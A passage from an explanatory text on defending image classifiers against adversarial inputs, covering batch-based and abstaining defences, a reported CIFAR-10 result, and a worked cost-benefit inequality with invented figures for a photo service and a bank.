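In ordinary learning, developers can avoid this problem. To label one new input with a method that needs a batch, they set aside some training examples, mix the new input in at random and run the method on the mixture. All the inputs come from the same distribution, so the new one is no more likely than the others to be mislabelled, and the average error rate applies to it.

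An attacker breaks this symmetry. The developer has only unaltered training examples to fill the batch, and the attacker knows which input is the real one and can direct all the damage at it. One error in 10,000 is an average error of 0.01%, well within the bound, but it is a complete failure for the person who submitted that input. If the developer also chooses the filler examples by a fixed rule, the procedure is again a function of one input, so the attacker faces a static classifier.

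#### Using a batch and declining

Palumbo and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their learner fits a classifier to the training data and the observed batch, then declines to classify any input within $\varepsilon/3$ of the decision boundary. In theory, the family of classifiers only has to contain one that makes no errors under perturbations of up to $2\varepsilon/3$. For an attack of 8 steps, that is about 5 steps instead of 16.

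The guarantee holds only if the classifier is stable around a point one third of the way from the original input to the observed one. The learner doesn't know where that point is, so it has to require stability throughout a larger region. Sometimes no classifier in the family meets that requirement, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

Palumbo and colleagues also built a practical version for deep networks and reported a robust accuracy of 73.9% on CIFAR-10, against 66.6% for the best static model at the time. The figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts declining to classify an attacked input as a success, while the static model had to give the right label. The best static model in the leaderboard results has since reached 75.28% without declining any inputs.

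### Weighing the gain against the cost

A defence that lowers the error rate under attack can still do more harm than good, because everyone whose input goes through it bears the cost. Let $a$ be the probability that someone has attacked an input and $H$ the harm from one error. Suppose the defence lowers the error rate on attacked inputs by $u$, raises it on unaltered inputs by $v$, and costs $c$ in computing per input. It is worthwhile on average if

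$$a\,u\,H\;>\;c+(1-a)\,v\,H.$$

The table works through two illustrations with invented figures.

| | Photo-sorting service | Bank checking large transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs attacked, $a$ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Harm per error, $H$ | £1 | £10,000 |
| Fall in error on attacked inputs, $u$ | 10 points | 20 points |
| Rise in error on unaltered inputs, $v$ | 0.5 points | 0.1 points |
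| Computing cost per input, $c$ | £0.0001 | £1 |
| Benefit per input | £0.000001 | £20 |
| Total cost per input | £0.0051 | £10.90 |

For every million photographs, the sorting service prevents one error under attack and causes about 5,000 new ones. Free computing would save only £100 of the £5,100 cost. The bank, by contrast, gains about £9 per transfer.

High stakes alone don't justify a defence. If $H$ rises, the harm prevented and the harm added both grow in proportion, and only the computing cost becomes less important. When that cost is negligible, the condition reduces to

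$$a>\frac{v}{u+v}.$$

With the photo service's error rates, the defence saves money only if someone attacks more than about 1 in 21 photographs, whether an error costs £1 or £1 million.

The bank's result depends heavily on how it measured $u$. If the 20-point gain was measured against an attacker unaware of the defence, and an attacker who knows about it cuts the gain to 5 points, the benefit falls to £5 and the defence loses money. The two kinds of error may also differ in cost. If wrongly stopping an honest transfer costs £50 in staff time and delay, the total cost falls from £10.90 to about £1.05, and even the 5-point gain is worthwhile. If the defence declines inputs, the calculation must also include the cost of having people review them.

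The attack probability $a$ isn't constant either. Attackers who find a weakness they can reuse will submit more attacks, so a low $a$ in last year's records may not last. A defence that deters them may be worth more than the inequality implies.

An operator can apply a defence to only some inputs. Suppose the photo service also supplies a few pictures to newspapers, where an error costs £1,000 and one picture in ten is an attempted deception. The same defence is then worth £10 per picture and costs about £4.50. The service should select these pictures by something the attacker can't alter, such as where they will appear. If it selects them by how suspicious they look, the attacker can design a picture that avoids the check.

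Even for those pictures, $u$ is an average. The defence may correct the label of one attacked picture, leave another wrong and mislabel a third that the static model would have labelled correctly. The operator can't tell which of these has happened to the picture on the screen.
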